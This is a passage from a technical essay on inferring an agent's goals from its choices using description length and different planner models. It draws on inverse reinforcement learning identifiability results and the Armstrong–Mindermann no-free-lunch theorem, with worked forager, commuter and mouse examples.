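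The remaining class is resource-bounded search. Suppose the planner looks two steps ahead and takes the most food it finds. In 85 choices it sees both places and picks the one with more food. In the other 15 it doesn't see the far place, so it takes the single unit nearby. This planner predicts all 100 choices, so encoding them takes 0 bits. Encoding the depth of two takes another 3 bits under the simple code for whole numbers in Grünwald's tutorial, which uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the number k.

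Limiting the planner's search doesn't make water a better explanation of the choices. The near place already has more water, and the 20 choices that give up 0.2 units are still violations. A limited search therefore rules out water as the utility unless the planner also makes random errors, in which case encoding the choices takes the same 72.2 or 42.4 bits as before.

So food wins with an error-rate planner, water wins with a Boltzmann-rational chooser, and food wins again with a two-step search.

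### Adding the bits for the planner and the utility function

Stating the utility function adds 10 bits to each description. The error rate or β adds about 3.3 bits for a record of 100 choices. Averaging over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, gives nearly the same result: 64.5 bits for food and 75.5 for water, excluding the 10 bits for the utility function.

The figure of 3.3 bits is approximate. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give an exact formula for the number of bits added by fitting a probability to yes-or-no data. The formula sums the probability of each possible record under its own best fit, then takes the logarithm. For 100 choices, the result is 3.7 bits.

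Two planners with the same number of parameters can differ in how many patterns they can fit, and the more flexible one should receive a larger complexity penalty. Cueva simulated two theories of risky choice with two parameters each and found that their penalties differed by 3.2 nats, or 4.7 bits. When the less flexible theory had generated the data, criteria that count parameters identified it only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, while a criterion that penalized flexibility identified it 99% of the time.

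This correction is small for the forager. Under the Boltzmann class, "water" is slightly more flexible than "food" because β affects the large and small differences separately. I estimate that this adds about a third of a bit to water's description, far too little to erase its 18.6-bit lead.

### Moving the horizon from the planner to the utility function

A third candidate, "food within two steps", counts food only if it is at most two steps from the forager. It takes 15 bits to state, 5 more than plain "food". In the 15 choices that caused trouble, the near place is now worth 1 and the far place 0, so the forager makes the best choice every time under this utility function. It therefore fits the behaviour perfectly under every planner class. The error-rate planner fits with an error rate of zero, and the Boltzmann-rational chooser fits with a very large β.

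A fourth candidate, "food plus twice the water", also fits the whole record perfectly. If a unit of water is worth w units of food, the 15 choices of the near place require w to be more than 1, and the 20 choices that give up a little water require it to be less than 10, so a value of 2 fits both. This utility takes 10 bits for each quantity and 3 bits for the number two, or 23 bits in all.

The totals, rounded to whole bits, include the utility function, the planner's parameter and the choices:

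| Planner class | Food | Water | Food within two steps | Food plus twice the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimiser | ruled out | ruled out | 15 | 23 |
| Error-rate planner | 74 | 86 | 18 | 26 |
| Boltzmann-rational chooser | 74 | 56 | 18 | 26 |
| Two-step search | 13 | ruled out | 18 | 26 |

The best description under each class saves between 82 and 87 bits out of 100, so the forager looks strongly goal-directed whichever class we choose. But the goal we infer depends on the class. With a two-step search the forager wants food, and with each of the other three classes it wants food within two steps.

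The saving is stable partly because the list of utility functions includes "food within two steps". If "food" and "water" were the only candidates, an exact optimiser of either would not fit the behaviour, and the best savings under the other planner classes would be 26, 44 and 87 bits. Adding the third candidate removes most of this variation because the utility function can then include the horizon that the planner lacks.

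Both of the best descriptions contain the number two, either as the depth of a search, at 3 bits, or as a condition in the utility function, at 5 bits. Moving it from the search to the utility function raises the total by only 2 bits, from 13 to 15. "Food within two steps" would therefore win if the search procedure took 3 more bits to state, or if the language had a shorter word for "nearby", even with no change in the forager.

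Comparing totals across classes rules out water but doesn't solve this problem. Grünwald and Roos allow such comparisons by adding the bits needed to name the class, which would be 2 bits for each of our four classes. Water's best total is 43 bits longer than the total for food with a two-step search. The two remaining descriptions are 2 bits apart and disagree about what the forager wants.

People make the same kind of trade when they describe human failings. *What are biases anyway* places bounded rationality in the procedure that predicts an action's consequences, and weakness of will in the utility function's weights on short-term preferences. It adds that most biases can be expressed in more than one of these forms.

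Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, provide a case in which the trade can be worked out mathematically. Their agents are perfectly patient, but they can only estimate the value of future events by running noisy simulations. Suppose that the noise has variance σ²t for an event t steps away, and that before simulating anything the agent expects values to average zero with variance τ². The best estimate then shrinks the simulated value towards zero:

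estimate = simulated value × τ² / (τ² + σ²t) = simulated value / (1 + kt), where k = σ²/τ².

On average, a reward of u at distance t therefore counts as u / (1 + kt). This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impatience. The same k can describe how impatient an agent is or how poorly it sees the future.

For the forager, the near place is worth 1/(1 + k) and the far one 3/(1 + 4k), so the near place is better whenever k is above 2. An impatient forager with k above 2 would choose the near place every time. A patient one with noisy foresight would usually choose it, but its estimates would vary, so it would sometimes go to the far place. The forager always goes to the near place, which is some evidence against this kind of noise but fits a fixed search limit well.

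To help the forager, we need to know which description is right. Showing it where the distant food is would help if it wants that food but can't see far enough, but would be useless if it values only nearby food. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

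### Length plus mismatch

These totals follow a general rule. Let L be the length of the planner-utility pair and n the number of choices. The expected total is

total = L + n × (H + D).

H is the entropy of the policy, the number of bits per choice that even a perfect description would need. It is the same for every description, so it cancels when we compare them. For the forager it is zero, because the forager always picks the same option in each kind of choice.

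D is the *mismatch*: the number of extra bits per choice that result from using the wrong probabilities. Information theorists call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a) and the description assigns it probability q(a), then

D = Σ π(a) log₂ [π(a) / q(a)],

averaged over situations according to how often they occur. A planner class usually allows several policies for the same utility function, one for each error rate or β. The mismatch of a utility function under a class is the smallest D that any of these policies achieves.

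For food under an error-rate planner, the closest policy has a 15% error rate, and the mismatch is 0.85 × 0.234 + 0.15 × 2.737 = 0.61 bits per choice. Dividing the earlier figures by 100 gives the other values: 0.72 for water under an error-rate planner, 0.42 for water under a Boltzmann-rational chooser, and 0 for food under a two-step search.

The rule also tells us when a longer utility function is worth its extra bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes this trade for codes in general: spending more bits on a distribution pays off if it is close enough to the one that generated the data. If one description is longer but has a smaller mismatch, it becomes the shorter one overall after

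(difference in length) / (difference in mismatch)

choices. With an error-rate planner, "food within two steps" takes 5 bits more than "food" and saves 0.61 bits a choice. The crossover comes at 5/0.61 = 8.2 choices, so it should lead from about the ninth choice onwards.

This figure is an average that assumes the different kinds of choice occur in their usual proportions. If the 100 choices came in random order, there would be about a one in four chance that none of the first eight involved the far food. "Food" would then fit all eight choices perfectly, and no evidence would yet favour the longer utility function.

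### Which reversals disappear with more data

If the forager makes 1,000 choices instead of 100, with the same mix, "food within two steps" beats "food" by about 600 bits under the error-rate planner. Under an exact optimiser, it wins as soon as the forager first passes up the far food, since that choice rules out "food" altogether. After only a few choices, the two classes can have different winners, because the shorter utility function still wins under the error-rate planner. More data removes this difference because the longer function has the smaller mismatch under both classes.

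The disagreement about food and water grows with more data instead. After 1,000 choices, food leads water by 112 bits under an error-rate planner, and water leads food by 186 bits under a Boltzmann-rational chooser. Two researchers using these different classes would become more certain of opposite answers, because the classes rank the mismatches differently and the effect of the mismatch increases with every choice.

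*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) gives the general theorem behind this. When none of the available hypotheses is true, belief concentrates on those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth as data accumulate. Data can therefore identify the best approximation within a class, but that approximation may involve the wrong utility function.

Reaching the crossover can also take longer than the formula suggests. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that learning at the usual speed generally requires the set of hypotheses to contain every mixture of its members. A set containing only food-seeking and water-seeking policies doesn't meet this condition, because it has no policy that seeks food half the time and water half the time.

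Studies of people choosing between gambles have found similar reversals. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2007), in *Models of Stochastic Choice and Decision Theories*, found that the ranking of seven decision theories depends on which error model they are paired with. For gambles, there is at least some evidence about which error model to avoid. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, note that a constant error rate is inadequate in most circumstances.

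More data doesn't change the 2-bit difference between food with a two-step search and "food within two steps" with an exact optimiser. Both have a mismatch of zero, so the totals are still 13 and 15 bits after a million choices. As long as the forager's search depth stays at two, both descriptions predict the same choice between any two places, so varying the amounts of food or the distances won't distinguish them either.

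### Raising the search budget

To distinguish the two descriptions, we have to change something that affects the planner but not the utility function. We could give the forager more time to search before it chooses, or mark the route to the far food, while keeping that food four steps away. If the forager wants food and its search was too short, it should now go to the far food. If it values only food within two steps, it should still take the near food.

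"Food plus twice the water" also predicts that the forager will keep taking the near place. A separate test with the original search budget can identify this utility by removing the extra water from the near place, so that the places differ only in food and distance.

| Description | Larger search budget | Original budget, no extra water |
|---|---|---|
| Food, with a limited search | far place | near place |
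| Food within two steps, with an exact optimiser | near place | near place |
| Food plus twice the water, with an exact optimiser | near place | far place |

A few trials are enough to distinguish the two best descriptions. Suppose we allow each description a 5% error rate, so that a single error can't rule it out. A correct prediction then takes 0.07 bits to encode and a wrong one takes 4.3 bits. One trial on which the descriptions disagree shifts the comparison by 4.2 bits, more than the 2 bits that separated them after 100 choices.

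If the forager goes to the far place, it evidently values food more than two steps away. Staying near is harder to interpret, because the forager may not care about distant food or may not have used the extra time to look further. To tell these apart, we would have to check that its search had improved, for example by testing whether it could now find its way through longer mazes to something else it wants. We would also have to make sure that the change didn't affect the utility function. Marking the route, for example, might attract a forager that likes markers.

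Jacob and colleagues suggest giving an agent with a limited search a hint at the start of its route. A hint could also serve as a test, because it makes the search easier without simplifying the maze, so an agent that merely disliked mazes would still stay away.

A mathematical result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) supports changing the planner in this way. It shows that observing how a Boltzmann-type planner that discounts future rewards acts on the same utility function under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that function up to a constant. A discount factor isn't the same as a search depth, but both control how much the future affects a choice. The two methods work for a similar reason, since the utility function stays fixed while the horizon changes.

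That result requires us to know the discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that if we get them wrong, there may be no utility function that reproduces the observed policies, or exactly one (up to a constant), which may be the wrong one. We would notice the mistake in the first case but not in the second, because the utility function fits perfectly. Their experiments are more encouraging, since with more than two agents only a small set of discount factors allowed any utility function to fit. For the forager, this is a reason to test several search budgets instead of two.

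Experiments with real foragers suggest that a short horizon in the utility function can be a mistake. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys two tasks. In one, they chose between a small drink soon and a larger one later. Fitting the hyperbolic formula to these choices gave values of k from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a drink lost half its value after 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. In the other, the monkeys could stay at a "patch" where the drinks kept getting smaller, or leave and wait up to 12.8 seconds for a fresh patch.

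If the monkeys had been as impatient as the first task implied, they would have stayed at the patch for a long time, but all four left much earlier. A rule that maximises the amount of drink per unit of time predicted their leaving times better than the fitted discount rates did, even though it had no parameters to fit. But after the researchers excluded extreme cases, three of the monkeys stayed slightly longer than the rule predicted.

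Blanchard and Hayden suggest that the monkeys had trouble understanding the structure of the first task. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes a related experiment that points to a more specific mistake, because the monkeys' choices fitted a model that maximises long-run reward but underestimates the pause after each drink. If a monkey overlooks part of that pause, taking the small drink soon seems to leave more time for further drinks than it does. The monkey then looks impatient, although the model contains no preference for earlier rewards.

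## Testing whether the inferred utility survives a change of planner

A researcher who had only offered the monkeys a choice between two drinks might have included impatience in the monkeys' utility function. To guard against this error, a careful researcher changes one part of the measurement at a time and checks whether the same utility function still scores best.

| What changes | Stable result | Unstable result |
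|---|---|---|
| Planner class | The same utility function wins, or one that makes the same actions best | A different one wins, by a margin that grows with the data |
| Noise parameter | The winner is the same for all plausible values of ε or β | The winner depends on the value |
| Search budget | With more time to search, the fitted budget rises and the utility function stays the same | Only a new utility function fits the new choices |
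| Environment | The pair fitted in one environment predicts choices in another | The pair fails and needs refitting |

An unstable result can also come from the way we run the check. With β fixed at 0.34, the record in which the commuter left her umbrella at home on ten cloudy mornings takes 81 bits to encode if getting soaked scores −10 and 88 bits if it scores −2. With β fixed at 1, it takes 107 and 71 bits, so the −2 function now gives the shorter encoding. The order changes because the two functions differ in scale, and a fixed β suits one scale better than the other. Doubling a utility function has the same effect as doubling β, so the value of β no longer matters if we may multiply each function by any positive number.

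### Which wrong planners do no harm

Inverse reinforcement learning infers utility functions from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong assumptions about the planner leave the inferred function equivalent to the true one. Suppose a system has utility function U and planner g, so we observe the policy g(U). We assume a different planner f and find a utility function V for which f(V) = g(U). They call f *robust* to g if every such V is equivalent to U. They also require that f can reproduce every policy g might return, and that inference using f would give a function equivalent to the true one if f were the right planner.

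"Equivalent" can mean that U and V have the same optimal policies in the given environment. A stricter meaning is that they rank all policies in the same order, from best to worst. The main theorems are:

| Assumed planner | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimiser | Not robust to any other planner | Not guaranteed even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann-rational chooser | Robust if the true planner gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | Robust only to a wrong β |
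| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Robust only to a wrong weight on entropy |

(The exact optimiser has an exception when there is only one situation and two actions. The Boltzmann-rational chooser here values each action as if it will act optimally afterwards. Maximum causal entropy, which MEG uses, takes its later mistakes into account through the soft Q-function.)

The theorem about optimal policies under the Boltzmann assumption has a short proof. Suppose that in each situation the true planner takes the best actions under U most often. A Boltzmann-rational planner with utility V also takes the best actions under V most often. If it reproduces the observed policy, the most frequent actions are best under both U and V, so the two utilities have the same optimal policies. Such a V exists for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, because some set of action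 values produces that policy and some utility function produces those action values.

Conversely, suppose the true planner's most frequent action under some utility U isn't a best action. A Boltzmann-rational chooser can reproduce this behavior only with a utility V that makes that action best, so U and V differ on which actions are best.

An error-rate planner meets the condition as long as ε is above zero and each best action remains more likely than each wrong one. Mistaking it for a Boltzmann-rational planner should therefore leave the optimal policies unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover the forager example, where switching between these two classes changed the inferred utility from food to water. The theorem allows V to be any utility function and requires it to reproduce the policy exactly. The example considered only food and water, and neither reproduced the policy exactly.

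The Boltzmann assumption is that the mouse takes its best action most often. On maze nights, the mouse most often turns left for a crumb because it can't find the cheese. Turning left isn't its best action, so the assumption gives the wrong answer about what the mouse wants.

The exact optimiser does worse because it behaves differently under each possible preference between actions. With two actions in one situation, left may be better, right may be better, or they may tie. If the true planner ever behaves differently from the optimiser, we will attribute its behaviour to the wrong one of these three preferences. The same argument works in larger environments.

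Even the two kinds of Boltzmann planner aren't interchangeable. In the example of the mouse choosing between two rooms with β = ln 4, if the value of the single cheese in room A is raised to 1.1, room A contains the best door. But a maximum causal entropy mouse still enters room B 59% of the time, because both doors there hide cheese worth 1. To explain this, an observer who assumes that the mouse expects to choose optimally once inside has to add a utility of 0.36 for room B itself. The observer then wrongly concludes that room B is the best choice.

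### Small errors with large effects

In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor (the number that shrinks a reward for each step of delay) would lead to similar optimal policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this isn't guaranteed. It measures the distance between utility functions on a scale from 0, for functions that rank all policies in the same order, to 1. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred and true utility functions isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5, and two functions that far apart have almost nothing in common. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

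For example, a mouse can eat a crumb worth 1 now, or enter a corridor and eat cheese worth 3 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cheese is worth 2.7, so the mouse should enter the corridor. Adding a toll of 180 for entering and a refund of 200 for leaving one step later doesn't change this, because the discounted refund is worth exactly 180. But with a discount factor of 0.89, the refund is worth only 178. The corridor is then worth 0.67, and the mouse should eat the crumb. With larger tolls and matching refunds, even smaller errors in the discount factor would matter.

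Counting the bits of the utility function partly protects a measure against this. Stating 180 and 200 takes about 32 bits in the simple code for whole numbers, so the function without the toll gives the shorter description when both functions fit. Skalse and Abate also suggest that restricting the set of utility functions might avoid some of their negative results, but they point out that the restricted set must still contain the true utility function.

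They also prove that no continuous planner, including both Boltzmann types, is robust to small changes in the observed policy. A mouse that goes to the cheese 51% of the time seems to like it, while one that goes 49% of the time seems to avoid it, so almost identical policies lead to opposite utility functions. Here the saving is only about 0.0003 bits per choice for either mouse, which is a clear warning that the inferred utility is fragile.

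### Evidence that inference degrades gradually

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure the error in the planner by the mismatch, in nats per action, of the true utility function under the assumed planner. Under certain conditions, they prove that

expected squared error in the utility's parameters ≤ (2/c) × mismatch.

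Halving the mismatch therefore halves the bound. The constant c describes how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the parameters change. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the value of chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it. They also show that without the condition a tiny mismatch can produce a huge error. However, their construction changes the planner's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which seems unlikely in practice.

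Another bound limits the mismatch that a wrong discount factor can cause, but it is too loose to be very useful. With five actions, utilities of at most 1 per step, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a mismatch of about 9 nats per action, while it takes only 1.6 nats to encode an action using a uniform distribution.

Their experiments are more informative. In three gridworlds, a simulated agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal whose value an observer had to infer. The agent's moves went astray 30% of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted, but the observer assumed a Boltzmann-type planner with neither bias. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the mismatch between the agent's planner and the assumed one.

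The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and then tried to infer where the players wanted to land. The inferred landing site became more accurate as they mixed more of the imitation policy into the assumed planner.

I think these results are encouraging for problems with few unknowns. In each experiment the observer had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so it could not have inferred anything like a hidden toll. The Lunar Lander planner also improved by becoming more like the correct planner, whereas someone making a real measurement has to improve the planner without knowing the correct one.

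### Learning the planner from data

If we don't know the planner, we could try to learn it along with the utility function. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) does this with a neural network that can represent many planning procedures. The paper simulates twelve demonstrators in 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some demonstrators are optimal, and others are short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or wrong about risks. Half of the twelve also add Boltzmann noise.

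The researchers tested each inferred utility function by planning optimally for it and measuring how much of the maximum true utility the plan earned. They also tested whether the planner and utility function together predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved. The table gives both results as percentages for the optimal demonstrator, along with the average percentage of utility earned across all twelve demonstrators.

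| Planner used for inference | Utility earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator | Utility earned, all demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 87.3 | 61.3 | 67.0 |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 73.9 | 59.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on tasks with known utilities | 86.9 | 62.0 | 89.5 |
| Network learned with the utility, starting near optimal | 88.5 | 63.6 | 86.4 |
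| Network learned with the utility, no such start | 2.6 | 72.4 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation with a soft maximum | 98.1 | 25.7 | 71.9 |

The network that learned everything from scratch predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions best, but its utility function was nearly useless. The exact calculation predicted worst but recovered the most useful utility function. (High accuracy was hard to achieve because many squares had several equally good moves.) Good predictions in a new environment therefore show that the planner and utility function work well together, but not that the utility function is right on its own.

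The table also fits the theory about exact optimisers. When the demonstrator was optimal with Boltzmann noise, the network trained to be optimal earned only 8.5%, compared with 90.7% for the Boltzmann network. The opposite mistake was much less harmful, since the Boltzmann network earned 73.9% with the noiseless optimal demonstrator.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helps little compared with the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network. That is true for the optimal demonstrator, but averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the two networks given either a good starting point or known utilities did better than the exact calculation. Both advantages are considerable, though. A measurer who doesn't know a system's goals usually can't supply examples in which its utility function is known, and starting from the assumption that the system is nearly optimal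 already means choosing a planner class.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

An agent's behaviour can also reveal more about its preferences under one planner class than under another. *Human irrationality*, which found that a correctly modelled bias can help inference, includes a simulated driver with four possible utility functions. Identifying the right one takes 2 bits of information. A driver that planned seven steps ahead revealed only 0.006 bits, because it merged into the same gap whatever its preferences about speed. One that planned five steps ahead revealed 0.81 bits, and one that planned three steps ahead revealed 1.00 bits. With some utility functions, these short-sighted drivers overtook by going off the road.

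This benefit depends on the observer knowing about the short-sightedness. *Human irrationality* reports that treating a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational can be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping one's initial beliefs. In one gridworld, a demonstrator who looked at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumed the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational concluded that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

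A roughly correct planner was often enough. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Observers also did better if they mistook a short planning horizon for heavy discounting, or the reverse. These results are compatible with the theorem about wrong discount factors, which concerns the worst case over all utility functions, because the random environments in these experiments had only 64 candidate utility functions.

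If a planner with a fixed horizon and a planner with heavy discounting lead to the same inferred utility, that is some evidence that the utility is right. Agreement between two planners that both ignore the horizon is weaker evidence, because they may share the same mistake.

### What new environments can settle

Suppose we observe the commuter only on cloudy mornings, when it rains 60% of the time. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −6 if getting soaked scores −10 and staying dry without an umbrella scores 0. The expected utility is also −6 if getting soaked scores 0 and staying dry without an umbrella scores −15. We can't tell these two functions apart by observing more cloudy mornings, and their lengths are nearly the same. But on a clear morning, with a 5% chance of rain, she should leave the umbrella at home under the first function and take it under the second.

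Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this problem is general. Even if we know that the system is an exact optimiser or either kind of Boltzmann planner, a utility function inferred in one environment can be as wrong as possible in another, and any change in the probabilities of outcomes can be enough to cause this. The solution is to observe the system in more than one environment, chosen so that the remaining candidate utility functions predict different behaviour.

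*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much experiments can reveal about a system's utility function if the system is an exact optimiser. No experiment can determine the function's units or zero point, or rule out that the system is indifferent to everything. An experimenter who can design environments freely can resolve all other ambiguity.

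The procedure starts by pairing up the states (the situations the system can be in) and letting the system stay in one or move to the other. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the best state, so with 1,024 states it takes ten rounds to find the best and another ten to find the worst. The experimenter then offers the system a choice between every other state and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the system is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, that state's utility is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round halves the range of possible values for a state's utility, and all states can be tested at the same time, so seven rounds determine every utility to within 0.01. This brings the total to 27 experiments.

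Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in 10-by-10 mazes where they could only place walls. One cell was worth 10 and five were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of the many methods they tried misestimated the value of at least one cell by more than 5. One reason is that an agent may walk through a cell because it values the cell or because the cell is on the way to something better. Moving the walls so that the cell is no longer on the way can show which explanation is right.

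The procedure relies on the system being an exact optimiser. Suppose a system treats a 40% chance of the best state as if it were 50%. It will be indifferent between a state whose true utility is 0.5 and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best state, so the search will settle on 0.4. Repeating the experiment will give the same wrong answer. Gambles with other prizes might expose the mistake, because distorted chances may not produce a consistent set of utilities. But if the planner is unrestricted, no set of environments can determine the utility, because a system that maximises U behaves the same in every environment as one that minimises −U.

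Experiments in several environments also assume that the planner stays the same across them. Shah and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and call it strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. If a fitted pair fails in a new environment, the system may have changed how it plans while keeping the same goal, as the monkeys may have done.

### From the utility function to the saving

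These results are about recovering the right utility function, but the saving can stay almost the same when the utility function is wrong. In the example of the mouse and the two rooms, the observer with the wrong planner adds a liking for room B and then reproduces the mouse's policy exactly. The mismatch is zero, so encoding the mouse's choices takes as many bits as it would with the right planner. The saving falls only by the bits needed to state the imaginary liking, which are negligible over a thousand visits.

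We also can't use the bound by Hong and colleagues to turn a good fit into a guarantee about the utility function. The bound depends on the mismatch of the *true* utility function under the assumed planner, which we don't know. We can estimate the mismatch of the best-fitting function, but this may be much smaller, because that function best compensates for the planner's faults. In the mouse example it is zero, although the true function has a positive mismatch.

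A change in the saving is easier to interpret. If the saving falls sharply under another planner class, and the record is long enough that the lengths of the pairs don't matter, then no utility function on the list reproduces the behaviour as well under that class as the best one did under the original class. We can establish this without knowing what the system wants. The remedy may be a longer list of utility functions or a different planner. A new environment can help us decide between them only if they predict different behaviour there.

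## How much freedom the planner may have before every utility fits

Suppose the commuter carries her umbrella on every cloudy morning, and someone claims that she loves getting soaked. If her planner is an exact optimiser, her behaviour rules out the claim. But the claim fits perfectly if her planner always picks the worst available action, or if it always picks the umbrella on cloudy mornings, regardless of her preferences.

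Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result, a "no free lunch" theorem: for every policy and every utility function, some planner maps that utility function to that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever utility function it receives. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the policy in every situation, so watching for longer doesn't help identify the utility function.

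Acting on a guess about the utility function can then go badly wrong. Suppose a helper chooses a policy on the commuter's behalf. The regret of that policy is the expected utility it loses compared with the best one. If V is the policy's expected utility under U, and the best and worst policies get V_max and V_min, then

regret under U + regret under −U = (V_max − V) + (V − V_min) = V_max − V_min.

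At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half the full range. On a cloudy morning, carrying the umbrella is worth −1 to the commuter and leaving it −6. A helper who always packs it loses nothing if we have her utility right and 5 units if we have it backwards. One who flips a coin loses 2.5 on average either way. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this bound from a 2017 theorem on corrupted rewards by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

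### Why simplicity doesn't remove the bad pairs

The obvious remedy is to prefer short descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann answer with three degenerate pairs that reproduce any deterministic policy:

- a planner that ignores its utility function and returns the policy, with a utility of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate utility, with a utility of 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else
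- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate utility, with −1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else

To show that these pairs are short, start from the shortest pair (P, U) that fits the policy. Apply P to U, which gives the policy. Wrap the policy in the instruction "return this, whatever the input", and attach a utility of zero. The result is the first degenerate pair, and each step adds only a short, fixed instruction. Hence

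K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(P, U) + c,

where c is the most that such steps can add in the chosen programming language. The same argument covers the other two pairs, with an instruction that turns the policy into a utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if its c is small. They grant that one could design a language in which the intended pair is the single digit 0 and every other pair is enormously long, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

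A degenerate pair does not need a long table. The robot in the 1,024-cell grid had a 210-bit description consisting of a target cell and a search procedure. A planner defined as "search for that cell and ignore the utility function" takes 210 bits plus the wrapper. The description still contains both the target and the search, but the target now counts as part of the planner.

The pair with the reversed utility keeps all of the system's real planning. For any planner P, let −P be the planner that does with U what P does with −U. Then −P applied to −U returns the same policy as P applied to U, and its description adds two negations. For the commuter, the original pair maximises a utility of −10 for getting soaked and −1 for carrying an umbrella. The reversed pair minimises a utility of +10 and +1 for the same outcomes. If "minimise" is as short as "maximise" and minus signs take bits, the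 reversed pair has the shorter description.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some planner makes any utility function fit any policy | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair | Proved |
| Reversing the utility function and the planner changes the length by at most c bits | Proved |
| The pair that people would endorse is much longer than the shortest | Conjectured |

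"Within c bits" is a weaker statement than it may appear. If each extra bit halves a description's prior probability, as is usual, a c of 20 bits allows odds of a million to one between two pairs of "comparable" length. A reviewer of the version Armstrong and Mindermann submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that c could be large and asked for an upper bound. The later version gives no number either, only the condition that c be a value "we feel is intuitively low enough".

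The conjecture matters more, because without it the endorsed pair might be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for it. First, human biases take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full description would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so any particular judgement contains information that the behaviour doesn't. Third, nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite thousands of years of trying.

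The first argument shows that the endorsed pair is long, but the policy is long too, so it must also be shown that the pair needs bits beyond those in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's best reason is that the endorsed pair lets us compute how far a person falls short of the optimum in every situation, whereas the degenerate pairs give a trivial answer, such as zero everywhere. The endorsed pair must therefore be long enough to specify both the policy and this pattern of mistakes. It is longer than the policy only if no short program derives the mistakes from the policy, and the main evidence for that is that nobody has written one. The NeurIPS reviewer called a version of this assumption strong and unjustified, but then found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing.

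The alternative is that the shortest program for the policy already works by applying the endorsed planner to the endorsed utility function. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would add a wrapper to that same program. This is plausible for the robot. It is an open question for people, although a brain that evolved piecemeal seems unlikely to divide neatly into a planner and a utility function.

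### Charging for time, or for only one part

Complexity measures that include running time don't help either. A planner that ignores its utility function runs as fast as the policy does. The greedy planner is slower, because it has to run the policy once for each available action to find the one that scores 1. With four actions, this adds about 2 bits under Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time. It could add thousands under a measure that adds the running time itself. In a proof sketch, Armstrong and Mindermann remove this extra running time by letting the planner read the utility function's source code. When the planner recognises a stored policy, it runs that policy once and returns the result.

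A time penalty can still change which program for the policy ranks first. For the robot, it ranked the search above a vast simulation. But a degenerate pair can wrap whichever program ranks first.

Limiting only the utility function's length fails because the first degenerate pair has a utility of zero, which is as short as a utility function can be. Limiting only the planner's length fails because the greedy planner is about as short as a planner can be. Requiring the two lengths to be similar would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that stores the policy for the left half of the grid in the planner and the policy for the right half in the utility function.

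### What a fixed planner class keeps out

The theorem relies on planners that ordinary measurements would exclude, so fixing the planner class in advance removes part of the problem. This table shows which devices remain available when utility functions can depend on actions.

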